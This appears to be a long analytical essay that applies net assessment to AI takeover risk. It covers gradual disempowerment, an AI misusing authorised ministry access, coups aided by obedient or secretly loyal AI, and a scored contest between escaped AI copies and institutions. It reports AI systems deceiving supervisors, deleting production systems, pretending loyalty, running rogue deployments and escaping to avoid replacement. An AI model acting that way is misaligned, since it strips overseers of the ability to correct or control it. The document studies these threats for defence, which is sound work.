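If a five-member committee decides by majority vote and two of its members are AIs, the three humans can still decide alone, but only if they all agree. Once a third AI joins in place of a human, the remaining two humans can't decide anything without an AI's vote.

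The remaining mechanism, agenda control, would leave the first row of the table unchanged. Suppose an AI narrows 20 options to three, and five humans choose among those three. The humans hold every vote, but they can't choose any of the 17 options they never saw. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the most subtle mechanism and places the threshold at the point where AI has shaped all the options that people see. People might not be able to reverse this, because the AIs would have to agree to return power, humans might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many decisions would be expensive.

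In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A military junta or a jury that must be unanimous also meets this condition, so it means a loss of *human* control only if AIs belong to that coalition or decide what reaches it. Moon and Boudreaux have defined what to measure, but nobody yet knows how close any real government is to the threshold.

Acemoglu et al. (2026) give a reason to expect a sudden change. In their economic model, people who work something out for themselves also add a little to shared knowledge. Accurate advice from AI agents improves each decision but gives people less reason to work things out themselves. If the advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back on that effort, the economy can pass a tipping point beyond which shared knowledge erodes. This result is theoretical, and nobody has observed such a collapse.

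Force ratios and nuclear deterrence are of little use in assessing this kind of takeover, because nobody attacks. Institutions could still threaten to withdraw the human workers the AI needs, but carrying out that threat would now be expensive. If years of delegation raised the cost of a shutdown from $1 billion to $50 billion, a shutdown to prevent a $100 billion loss would be justified only if the chance of that loss were above 50 percent, instead of above 1 percent. An assessor would therefore compare how fast an institution delegates work to AI with how fast it could take the work back, and ask how long it could operate without AI and how many of its staff still know how to do the work.

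### Misusing authorised access

An AI with a definite aim would not have to wait for society to change before gaining power. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a threat model called "institutional compromise," in which economic or political pressure leads an institution to give an AI agent access to powerful systems. The agent then exploits or mishandles that access and causes significant harm.

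Their example is a defence ministry that rushes to install an AI to manage military supplies, with little testing by people trying to make it fail. The AI can use the ministry's inventories, purchasing, transport and budgets. It pursues efficiency so aggressively that it starts rerouting supplies according to its own assessment of threats. When supervisors ask questions, it gives plausible answers that hide how much it is deciding. Within six months the ministry has adapted its procedures to the AI, and overriding it would disrupt operations. The ministry discovers the problem only during a war, when troops at the front run short of supplies.

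This AI avoids most of the difficulties that an escaped AI would face. The ministry pays for its electricity and repairs, so it doesn't have to steal money or hide on rented computers, and it is already inside, so it doesn't have to break in. An assessor can therefore ignore the ministry's defences against outside hackers and the AI's lack of resources. Attribution is easy, since everyone knows which system is making the decisions. It matters much more whether the staff can recognise a bad decision, whether they have information that didn't come from the AI, and whether they can override it without stopping everything else.

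Bollinger and colleagues argue that AI systems already have the abilities this threat requires. In December 2025, for example, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business received a routine request to fix a bug and decided to delete and rebuild the whole production environment, causing a 13-hour outage. They also cite the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which examined more than 183,000 conversations with AI that users posted publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents related to scheming, such as deceiving users or evading safeguards, and the monthly count rose 4.9-fold over the period.

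The incidents make up about 0.4 percent of the conversations, but that is not the rate in ordinary use, because people are more likely to post strange conversations than dull ones. Some of the rise may also reflect growing use of AI agents. The evidence shows that deployed systems sometimes deceive people, but it is far from showing that one could quietly redirect a ministry for six months. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has confirmed a real case of the kind they want to detect.

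The paper's example would also not be a takeover, because an AI that ruins an army's supplies weakens a country without gaining control of it. To go further, the AI would have to use its position deliberately, for example by awarding contracts to companies it controlled or by acquiring computers outside the ministry. The paper, which appeared in June, cited assessments that deployed systems could not yet acquire such computers on their own. The Hugging Face break-in a month later makes those assessments look less reassuring, although the agents were in a hacking test, not working in a ministry.

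### Coups with obedient machines

Some people might welcome an AI inside an institution because it would obey them when others wouldn't. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) starts from the observation that even dictators need soldiers to carry out orders and officials to administer the country. Any of these people can refuse, and leaders who replace them with machines loyal to themselves remove that check.

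A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to cooperate, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of doing so. All ten cooperate with a probability of

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11 percent.

If machines that always obey replace eight of the commanders, the probability rises to 0.8² = 64 percent. But real commanders watch one another, and Forethought's researchers note that coups often succeed by seeming inevitable. They imagine an army in which most officers rely on the same AI adviser. A few plotters hack it, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

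This could work without a fully automated army, since a few battalions have been enough for some past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Plotters could also start at an AI company. A chief executive might secretly order the company's AI systems to make the next generation loyal to that executive, and each generation could pass the loyalty on until an army bought one of the systems. Or a few executives or officials might keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to hack military robots or design new weapons.

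All of these plans require far more capable AI than existed when Forethought published the study in April 2025, and most require armies to give weapons much more autonomy. They also start with ambitious people rather than an AI acting on its own, but the same automation would help a rogue AI. To turn a human army against its government, the AI would have to deceive or recruit many people, but it might take control of an automated army through a single flaw in software that most of the machines share. Forethought's researchers add that plotters might unknowingly use an AI that was only pretending to be loyal, win power with its help and then lose that power to it.

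Machines could also be a better safeguard than soldiers if developers trained them to refuse illegal orders. Forethought recommends such training but acknowledges that it would be hard to specify. In a constitutional crisis, for example, a president and a court might each accuse the other of breaking the law, and the machines would have to decide which was right.

A country's total military strength is a poor guide to whether it could resist a coup, because plotters need only the forces that matter in the capital for a few hours or days. Nuclear weapons don't help either, since a government can't threaten its own capital with them. The local balance of forces still matters. An assessor would also want to know how many people must cooperate for an order to take effect, how many of the nearby units are automated, and who could countermand the order.

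### Would anyone notice and stop it?

Institutions can protect themselves by using several suppliers, as the Pentagon does. Its AI portal, GenAI.mil, began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The Pentagon has also shown that it can drop a supplier. In February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company objected that the military might use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. An appeals court upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter its Claude models to keep them from performing some national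 security functions.

This is good evidence that a large army can still say no to an AI company. But doing so can be slow. The Pentagon was still removing Claude seven months after the dispute began, though the lawsuits may explain part of the delay. The case also shows that a government that dislikes one AI company's terms of service can buy from another, which weakens one of Forethought's safeguards. Its researchers hope these terms will restrain governments, because a government can't change them alone.

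Using AI models from several suppliers protects an army well against a secret loyalty in one company's model. It offers less protection against flaws that the models share, and staff may all choose the most capable model anyway, as in Forethought's story of the hacked adviser.

Growing dependence should also be easier to see than a secret attack. Bollinger and colleagues point out that purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings go back decades, so outsiders could look for changes after an institution adopted AI. But these records show spending and contracts, not the options that an AI left off a list. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, although a ministry that overrides fewer each year may have either a better AI or less attentive staff. An auditor could tell the difference by planting some bad recommendations and counting how many the staff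 caught.

Noticing the problem may not be enough to stop it, because each act of delegation can be sensible on its own. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that institutions will reliably keep one another in check. If AI took most jobs, for example, a government could tax AI companies and support everyone else. It would then no longer need taxes from the people who depend on it for their income.

Courts still have power over these arrangements. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that in August a California judge found a parallel designation of Anthropic to be unlawful retaliation. But both parties to these cases knew about the dispute and could afford lawyers. If an AI gradually took over a ministry's decisions, there might be no single decision to challenge, and nobody might know they had a reason to sue.

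Competition with foreign rivals gives each government a reason to delegate to AI faster. The Pentagon's top AI official has rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to Graham. But rivals are unlikely to run their armies on one another's AI. An AI that controlled the American government from inside would still face Chinese and Russian forces outside its control, including their nuclear weapons. An assessor could then compare two sides again, counting American forces on the AI's side.

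## What does a full assessment look like, and how far can it be trusted?

An assessor can compare two sides only if it is clear who belongs to each, so a worked example is easiest with an AI that has escaped from its developer and holds no official position. The example follows the usual steps of a net assessment: defining the contest, describing both sides, choosing a criterion and looking for anything that would reverse the result.

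### The contest

The attacker is a population of copies of one model, about as capable as the best models of late 2026. The copies share the goal of lasting control. They run at several cloud companies on 20,000 H100-equivalents that they have stolen or rented with stolen money. Under Karnofsky's assumptions, each chip can run about six copies at 30 percent of top speed, which gives about 120,000 copies. The chips draw about 22 megawatts and make up roughly 0.13 percent of the world's AI computing power as of January 2026.

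The defender is a coalition of the United States, its allies, and the main cloud companies and AI developers. China stays outside the coalition but does not shelter the AI.

This attacker has already done more than real AI systems probably could in early 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR examined whether these agents could set up a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of AI agents that nobody has authorised or knows about, and whether they might try. It concluded that they could plausibly have started small ones but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR relied on the companies' goodwill, since any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the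 release of its information.

Published scenarios often start with a similar escape. *What if Agent-4 breaks out?* compares several scenarios in which AIs copy themselves freely across the cloud, as background for an alternative version of *AI 2027*. In that version, uncontrolled copying begins in mid-2026, and a much more capable model escapes in October 2027 after discovering that its developer plans to replace it with a safer one.

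The assessment covers two years, which is too short for robots to replace the tens of millions of people that AI depends on. Over ten years, the AI might not need those people, and the result could be different. In *Two Moonshots*, an exercise from the same RAND series as *Robot Insurgency*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' advice depended on how much time they assumed they had and what they meant by AGI.

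The AI wins if, after two years, the coalition can no longer remove it and its position no longer depends on luck or concealment. The institutions win if they can still shut down any copies they find and keep essential services running, even if a few copies survive on hidden machines without controlling anything important. The condition about luck matters because a lead can be temporary. RAND researchers describe two views of AGI, one in which rivals imitate the leader until its advantage erodes and another in which the leader entrenches itself permanently. They note that people debating this have no shared framework for telling temporary and lasting advantages apart.

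### Both sides in one table

The table scores each side from 0 to 10 on four dimensions. The scores are invented, and the one for the AI's cognition is deliberately generous.

| Dimension | Rogue agents | Institutions | AI's score | Institutions' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Fast and tireless; best where a machine can check the work | Slower people, with AI that may be months behind or hard to trust | 10 | 3 |
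| Supply | 20,000 chips; other people own the power, cooling and spare parts | Nearly all chips, power stations, factories and armies | 1 | 9 |
| Organisation | Instant copies with a common goal, but shared blind spots and neglected checks | Legal authority and varied staff, but rivalry and secrecy | 5 | 4 |
| Adaptation | New software methods within hours, but experiments risk exposure | Slow decisions, but the power to change rules and cut off electricity | 5 | 4 |

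Cognition and organisation have separate rows because an agent can be good at one and poor at the other. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) treats technical and organisational capability as separate dimensions. For example, an agent that writes excellent code may still fail when the information it needs is spread among several departments whose managers want different things.

The Pentagon has used a more careful scoring method for military technology. *Net Technical Assessment* (Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran, 2024) describes day-long workshops that RAND ran for military officers, strategists and technical experts. Participants considered each technology in three situations: peacetime competition, hostile acts short of war, and major combat. They proposed uses for it and scored each use from 0 to 5 on how much advantage it would give and on how soon the armed forces could have it. Every score had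 a written definition. For example, a 2 for advantage meant a convenient improvement, and a 5 meant a fundamental change in how the US military operates.

Schmid and his co-authors warn against measuring how advanced each country is in a technology and declaring the leader the winner. An army stops missiles with missile defences, so an assessor should compare one side's missiles with the other side's defences. Similarly, the assessor should compare an AI's skill at finding software flaws with how quickly hospitals and power companies install fixes. The relevant comparison may therefore be between the AI's 10 for cognition and the institutions' 4 for adaptation, rather than their 3 for cognition.

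### How the combination rule decides the verdict

To reach a single verdict, an assessor has to combine the four scores. The table shows the results of three simple rules for doing this, first for the AI alone and then for an AI with human partners. The partners raise the AI's supply score from 1 to 4 and lower the institutions' from 9 to 8.

| Rule | AI alone | Institutions | AI with partners | Institutions |
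|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | **21** | 20 | **24** | 19 |
| Multiply the scores | 250 | **432** | **1,000** | 384 |
| Take the lowest score | 1 | **3** | **4** | 3 |

When the AI is alone, it comes out slightly ahead of the institutions under addition but behind them under the other two rules. With human partners, it comes out ahead under all three.

Small changes can also reverse the result. If the assessor counted supply twice, the institutions would have the higher sum, 29 to 22. Under multiplication, the AI would tie with a supply score of 432 ÷ 250 ≈ 1.7, so a one-point error in that score could change the winner.

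Drawing the scores instead of adding them doesn't avoid the problem. SCSP's *Standardized Framework*, from an American think tank, rates the United States and China from 1 to 5 on five dimensions and plots them on a radar chart. Each score is a distance from the centre, and lines join the points into a shape. Readers will naturally compare the areas of the shapes. With four scores *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in order around the chart, the area is

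½ (*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*).

This gives 45 for the AI and 45.5 for the institutions when the order follows the table above. If the designer swaps supply and organisation without changing any scores, it gives 55 for the AI and 48 for the institutions, so the AI now looks stronger.

The right rule for combining scores depends on the threat. Adding them makes sense when one strength can replace another, as when an AI short of chips earns money to rent more. Multiplying them makes sense when each strength is useless without the others. The lowest score matters most when a plan fails if any one of several requirements is missing, as in RAND's study of extinction, where four capabilities were required.

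Sienicki and Sienicki caution that multiplying every factor has a strong consequence, because a zero anywhere makes the whole result zero. An assessor needs a reason to believe this for the particular threat. An AI that releases a pathogen, for example, could do lasting harm even if it stopped running the next day, so a zero for its later supplies wouldn't make the attack harmless. They suggest a more flexible form:

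*ρ* = *σ*(*b*₀ + Σ *b*ᵢ*z*ᵢ + Σ *b*ᵢⱼ*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ)

Each *z* is a factor such as autonomy or access, and each *b* is a weight. The first sum adds the factors separately, the second lets pairs of factors strengthen or weaken each other, and *σ* turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. The formula can behave more like addition or more like multiplication, depending on the weights. Nobody has measured the weights, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer the formula only as an illustration.

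The two sides may also need different rules. An attacker who only wants to cause damage can choose its best method and the defenders' weakest point, so the AI's highest score, 10, would be compared with the institutions' lowest, 3. But the AI in this example wants lasting control, so it has to keep its chips running, coordinate its copies and survive the response at the same time. Multiplying scores or taking the lowest suits that aim better than adding them, and both methods favour the institutions. The institutions would therefore probably win this contest unless the AI found partners with substantial resources. A government that sheltered it, or a cloud company that it secretly controlled, might be enough.

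Averaging several experts' scores can hide how fragile such a verdict is. Suppose seven of ten experts give the AI a supply score of 1 and the other three give it a 4. The average is 1.9, and multiplying the scores then puts the AI ahead by 475 to 432, although seven of the ten experts' own scores put the institutions ahead. Schmid and colleagues handled disagreement by finding where votes differed most, asking participants to explain their votes, and then holding another vote. If the experts still disagreed, an assessor would learn more from the two groups' reasons than from the average.

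### What if an AI can try again?

The scores compare the sides in a single contest, but an AI that fails might get another chance, or a different AI might escape. Suppose a takeover has four stages: escaping, acquiring computing power, gaining control of important institutions and keeping it. If the AI has a 50 percent chance at each stage, one attempt succeeds with a probability of

0.5⁴ = 6.25 percent.

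If it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.0625)¹⁰ ≈ 48 percent.

An unlikely takeover could therefore become about as likely as not, without any improvement in the AI.

Real attempts would not be independent, because both sides would learn from each failure and many conditions would be the same each time. The table gives the chance of at least one success in ten attempts under four assumptions. In every row, the first attempt has a 6.25 percent chance of success.

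| Assumption | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|
| The attempts are independent | 48% |
| There is an even chance that the defences have a lasting flaw, which gives each attempt a 12.5% chance; otherwise every attempt fails | 37% |
| Institutions learn, and each failure halves the chance of the next attempt | 12% |
| The AI learns, and each failure raises the chance of the next attempt by a fifth | 84% |

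The gap between 12 and 84 percent comes entirely from which side learns faster. In this calculation, adaptation matters far more than a small edge in any other dimension. The number of attempts also matters, and it depends on how the institutions respond to the first one. There could be many more if they treated it as an ordinary software fault, but there might never be a second if they searched every large data centre for hidden copies.

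An AI can practice only some stages. It can try to break into thousands of computers and learn from each failure, but nobody can rehearse a first strike on a real nuclear arsenal, as Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours points out.

The stages of a single attempt may be linked as well. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that seemingly separate safeguards can fail together if they rely on the same communications, institutions or information. If the safeguards at all four stages depended on one monitoring system, and that system had a 50 percent chance of missing the AI, a single attempt could have a 50 percent chance of success instead of 6.25 percent. Adding a fifth safeguard that used the same monitor would not lower that chance.

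### Where published verdicts place the deciding factor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most pessimistic well-known verdict in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They expect it to discover technologies beyond human science, copy itself in minutes and perhaps think thousands of times faster than people, and they compare humanity's position to that of cavalry from 1825 fighting a present-day army.

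In this account, cognition decides the outcome because everything else follows from it. The account also concerns a much stronger AI than the one in the worked example, a system smarter than humanity collectively. A score capped at 10 can't represent that. If the AI's cognition score were 100, multiplying the scores would favour it by 2,500 to 432, but comparing the lowest scores would still favour the institutions by 3 to 1. Much of the dispute about superintelligence is about which of these rules is right, that is, whether enough intelligence can make up for any shortage of supplies.

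Sceptics think the outcome depends mainly on experiments, construction and other physical work. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. A new weapon needs special materials, precise machinery and repeated tests, and intelligence can shorten this work only so far. The number of academic papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, but progress has not obviously accelerated. Sceptics also doubt that an AI could inspire the loyalty that Napoleon did, because he relied heavily on his physical presence and his record of victories. If the AI used a human front man, it would depend on that person to keep its followers loyal.

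One reply is that costs in many industries fall quite predictably as companies put in more effort, which suggests that more researchers help. AI systems would also exchange ideas much faster than people. Where a computer can check the answer, the mathematical proofs of 2026 have greatly weakened some sceptics' earlier argument that an AI couldn't improve at science by practising, as game-playing programs do. They have not weakened the point about aircraft carriers, since nobody can check a new hull or a new drug by computation alone.

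*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) takes a position between these. The questions are how hard it is to give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend, whether an AI with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. On the second, Kraus, like Narayanan and Kapoor, distinguishes intelligence from power. Better security at AI companies and biology laboratories would make it harder for an AI to steal its own weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or start a pandemic. By the time a superintelligence exists, there could also be billions of other capable AI agents, some of which might help people resist. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity wouldn't know how to keep those agents on its side, so they might collude with each other instead. Kraus answers that people may be able to prevent widespread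 collusion without perfect control of the agents.

Kraus also criticises the book's story of a takeover by an AI called Sable. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers do no real safety testing, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. He thought the world would be more alert by the time AI reached that level. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which allows a partial check of his prediction. As he expected, people were watching. Developers tested and monitored their models that year, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training after one alert. But they did not notice the break-in at Hugging Face in time to prevent it.

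The report by Sienicki and Sienicki, published in October 2026, gives no probability of takeover or extinction. They place the deciding factor in the barriers between a dangerous capability and a permanent loss, and in what could still be saved if the barriers failed. They divide the total probability *P*(*E*) of a permanent loss into two parts:

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*C*)(1 − *Q*) + *P*(*E* without *C*).

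*C* is a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding permanent loss if it happens. For example, if a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance and people would avoid permanent loss in 90 percent of cases, the risk of permanent loss through catastrophe is 1 percent. If there is also a 3 percent chance of losing control gradually without any catastrophe, the total risk is 4 percent. An assessment of open conflict covers only the 1 percent, so even a perfect defence against rogue agents would leave three-quarters of the risk.

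The formula also shows why *Q* alone is a poor measure of safety. Defences that prevented only the milder catastrophes would leave the severe ones, so *Q* would fall even though the world had become safer.

Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) emphasise relations between states in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that humans can keep meaningful agency alongside AI only if a global security arrangement keeps rival powers stable enough to build the necessary institutions. The worked example supports giving relations between states some weight, because it assumes that China does not shelter the AI. The verdict could reverse if China, or any other state with large data centres, sheltered it.

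Most of these accounts can agree on the AI's starting position. They disagree about how long the AI would take to raise its supply score and whether institutions would act first. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the rise to be fast and nearly unstoppable, sceptics expect it to take years, and Kraus thinks it depends on precautions that people could still take.

### Objections to using the method on AI

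**No assessment can be checked against past cases**, because no AI has fought a coalition of states. A commentary in War Room warns that strategists may dismiss the threat because it lies outside human experience. It adds that most advanced AI development happens outside armies, so the usual methods of judging an opponent's strength may miss it.

Net assessment developed partly because analysts faced an unprecedented kind of war. *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions* notes that measures such as captured territory meant little for a nuclear conflict, so analysts needed new ones. The method can therefore organise thinking about a contest that has never happened. But the superpowers never fought a nuclear war that would have tested those assessments, so the Cold War can't show that the method predicts such contests accurately. Parts of an AI takeover do have precedents, including break-ins,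 fraud and unauthorised coordination between agents. An assessor can test those parts but should be much less confident about how they would combine.

**AI changes faster than it can be assessed.** Schmid and colleagues completed 17 technology assessments in 18 months, which was quick by Pentagon standards. Over 18 months, the length of task that AI agents can complete would grow about sixfold if it doubled every seven months, or 64-fold if it doubled every three. METR's assessment covered four weeks ending in mid-March, and by July hundreds of OpenAI's agents were attacking Hugging Face.

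A finding that institutions are ahead may be out of date within months, so assessors can repeat a short assessment often, as METR tentatively planned to do in late 2026. They can also report a threshold, such as how many chips an AI would have to keep control of during a determined search before institutions lost their lead. A threshold stays useful for longer because readers can compare it with new evidence. But thresholds go out of date too. If a new model needed a tenth of the computing power per copy, the same number of chips would support ten times as many copies.

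**Assessors can't imagine a smarter opponent's moves.** *The Singleton Paradox*, from the US Marine Corps University, quotes the organisation theorist Haridimos Tsoukas on how formal organisations see the world mainly through their own categories. Officers, for example, might overlook an AI's accountants because they are looking for its army. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a related difficulty for evaluators at the UK's AI Security Institute, who have to test systems that may exceed them on key tasks.

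This objection is serious, but an assessor can say something about an opponent's chances without predicting its moves. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can predict that Leela won't win with only a king, even though nobody can predict which moves it will play. Similarly, an AI that depends on data centres must keep them supplied with electricity, whatever its plan. Assessors can therefore concentrate on what every plan would need.

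Assessors should expect less from studying the opponent's habits. This worked fairly well against the Soviet Union because its bureaucracy changed slowly. *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions* recounts that RAND analysts expected the Soviets to base their bombers deep inside the country, along the Trans-Siberian Railway, where they would be safer. The Soviets instead kept using exposed runways near their borders, built for older aircraft. An analyst who allowed for habit might have predicted this. The same post argues that such knowledge soon loses its value against a flexible, unpredictable opponent, and that it is better to be able to change course quickly. A rogue AI that could rewrite its own methods within hours would probably be that kind of opponent.

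A list of what every plan needs can still be wrong, because an AI might find a route that makes some item unnecessary. An assessor could allow for this explicitly. Suppose the known routes to takeover have a combined 6.25 percent chance of success and the assessor allows 10 percent for an independent route that nobody has thought of. The total is

1 − 0.9375 × 0.9 ≈ 16 percent,

and most of it comes from a number with no direct evidence behind it. Stating the number at least lets readers see how much of the conclusion depends on it. Assessors could also ask the strongest available AI to play the attacker in a war game. It might find routes that people had missed, though they could not be sure that it was trying its hardest.

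### Indicators worth tracking

General benchmark scores are a poor guide to when an assessment needs revising. Participants at a January workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) found benchmarks poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether AI can automate large parts of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or affect military outcomes. The table adds indicators for the other dimensions.

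| Dimension | What to measure | Change that would favour the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Share of research that AI completes without help, especially research that needs physical experiments | Fast progress outside mathematics and software |
| Supply | Chips that a rogue deployment could obtain and keep during a search | Copies survive for months on thousands of chips |
| Supply | Number of people needed to keep data centres and their suppliers running | A fall from tens of millions to thousands |
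| Organisation | How well teams of agents handle divided authority and conflicting interests | Large teams outperform single agents without human help |
| Adaptation | Time from an agent's first dangerous act until people stop it | Agents learn new methods faster than people respond |
| Dependence | How long essential services can run without AI | A shutdown becomes too costly to order |

The supply indicators deserve the most attention in the worked example, because a small change in the supply score reverses the verdict. The public knows less about these indicators than about AI's performance in mathematics. Cloud companies could help by hiding harmless test programs on their own machines and publishing how long their security staff took to find them.

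Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring separately how often people detect a dangerous behaviour in time, how often they stop it once they have detected it, and how often essential functions recover from the damage. In an invented example, if people detect 80 percent of attacks in time and stop 70 percent of those, 44 percent get through. If essential functions recover from 90 percent of the attacks that get through, 4.4 percent of all attacks cause lasting damage. Raising the detection rate to 90 percent would reduce this only to 3.7 percent, while raising the recovery rate to 95 percent would reduce it to 2.2 percent. With real figures, improving detection might help more than improving recovery. Tests on small incidents also may not predict how people would cope with a large one.

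The measurements also need consistent definitions over several years. If one company counts every unauthorised message between agents as an incident and another counts only break-ins, a rising total could mean that agents have become more dangerous or that more companies are using the broader definition.
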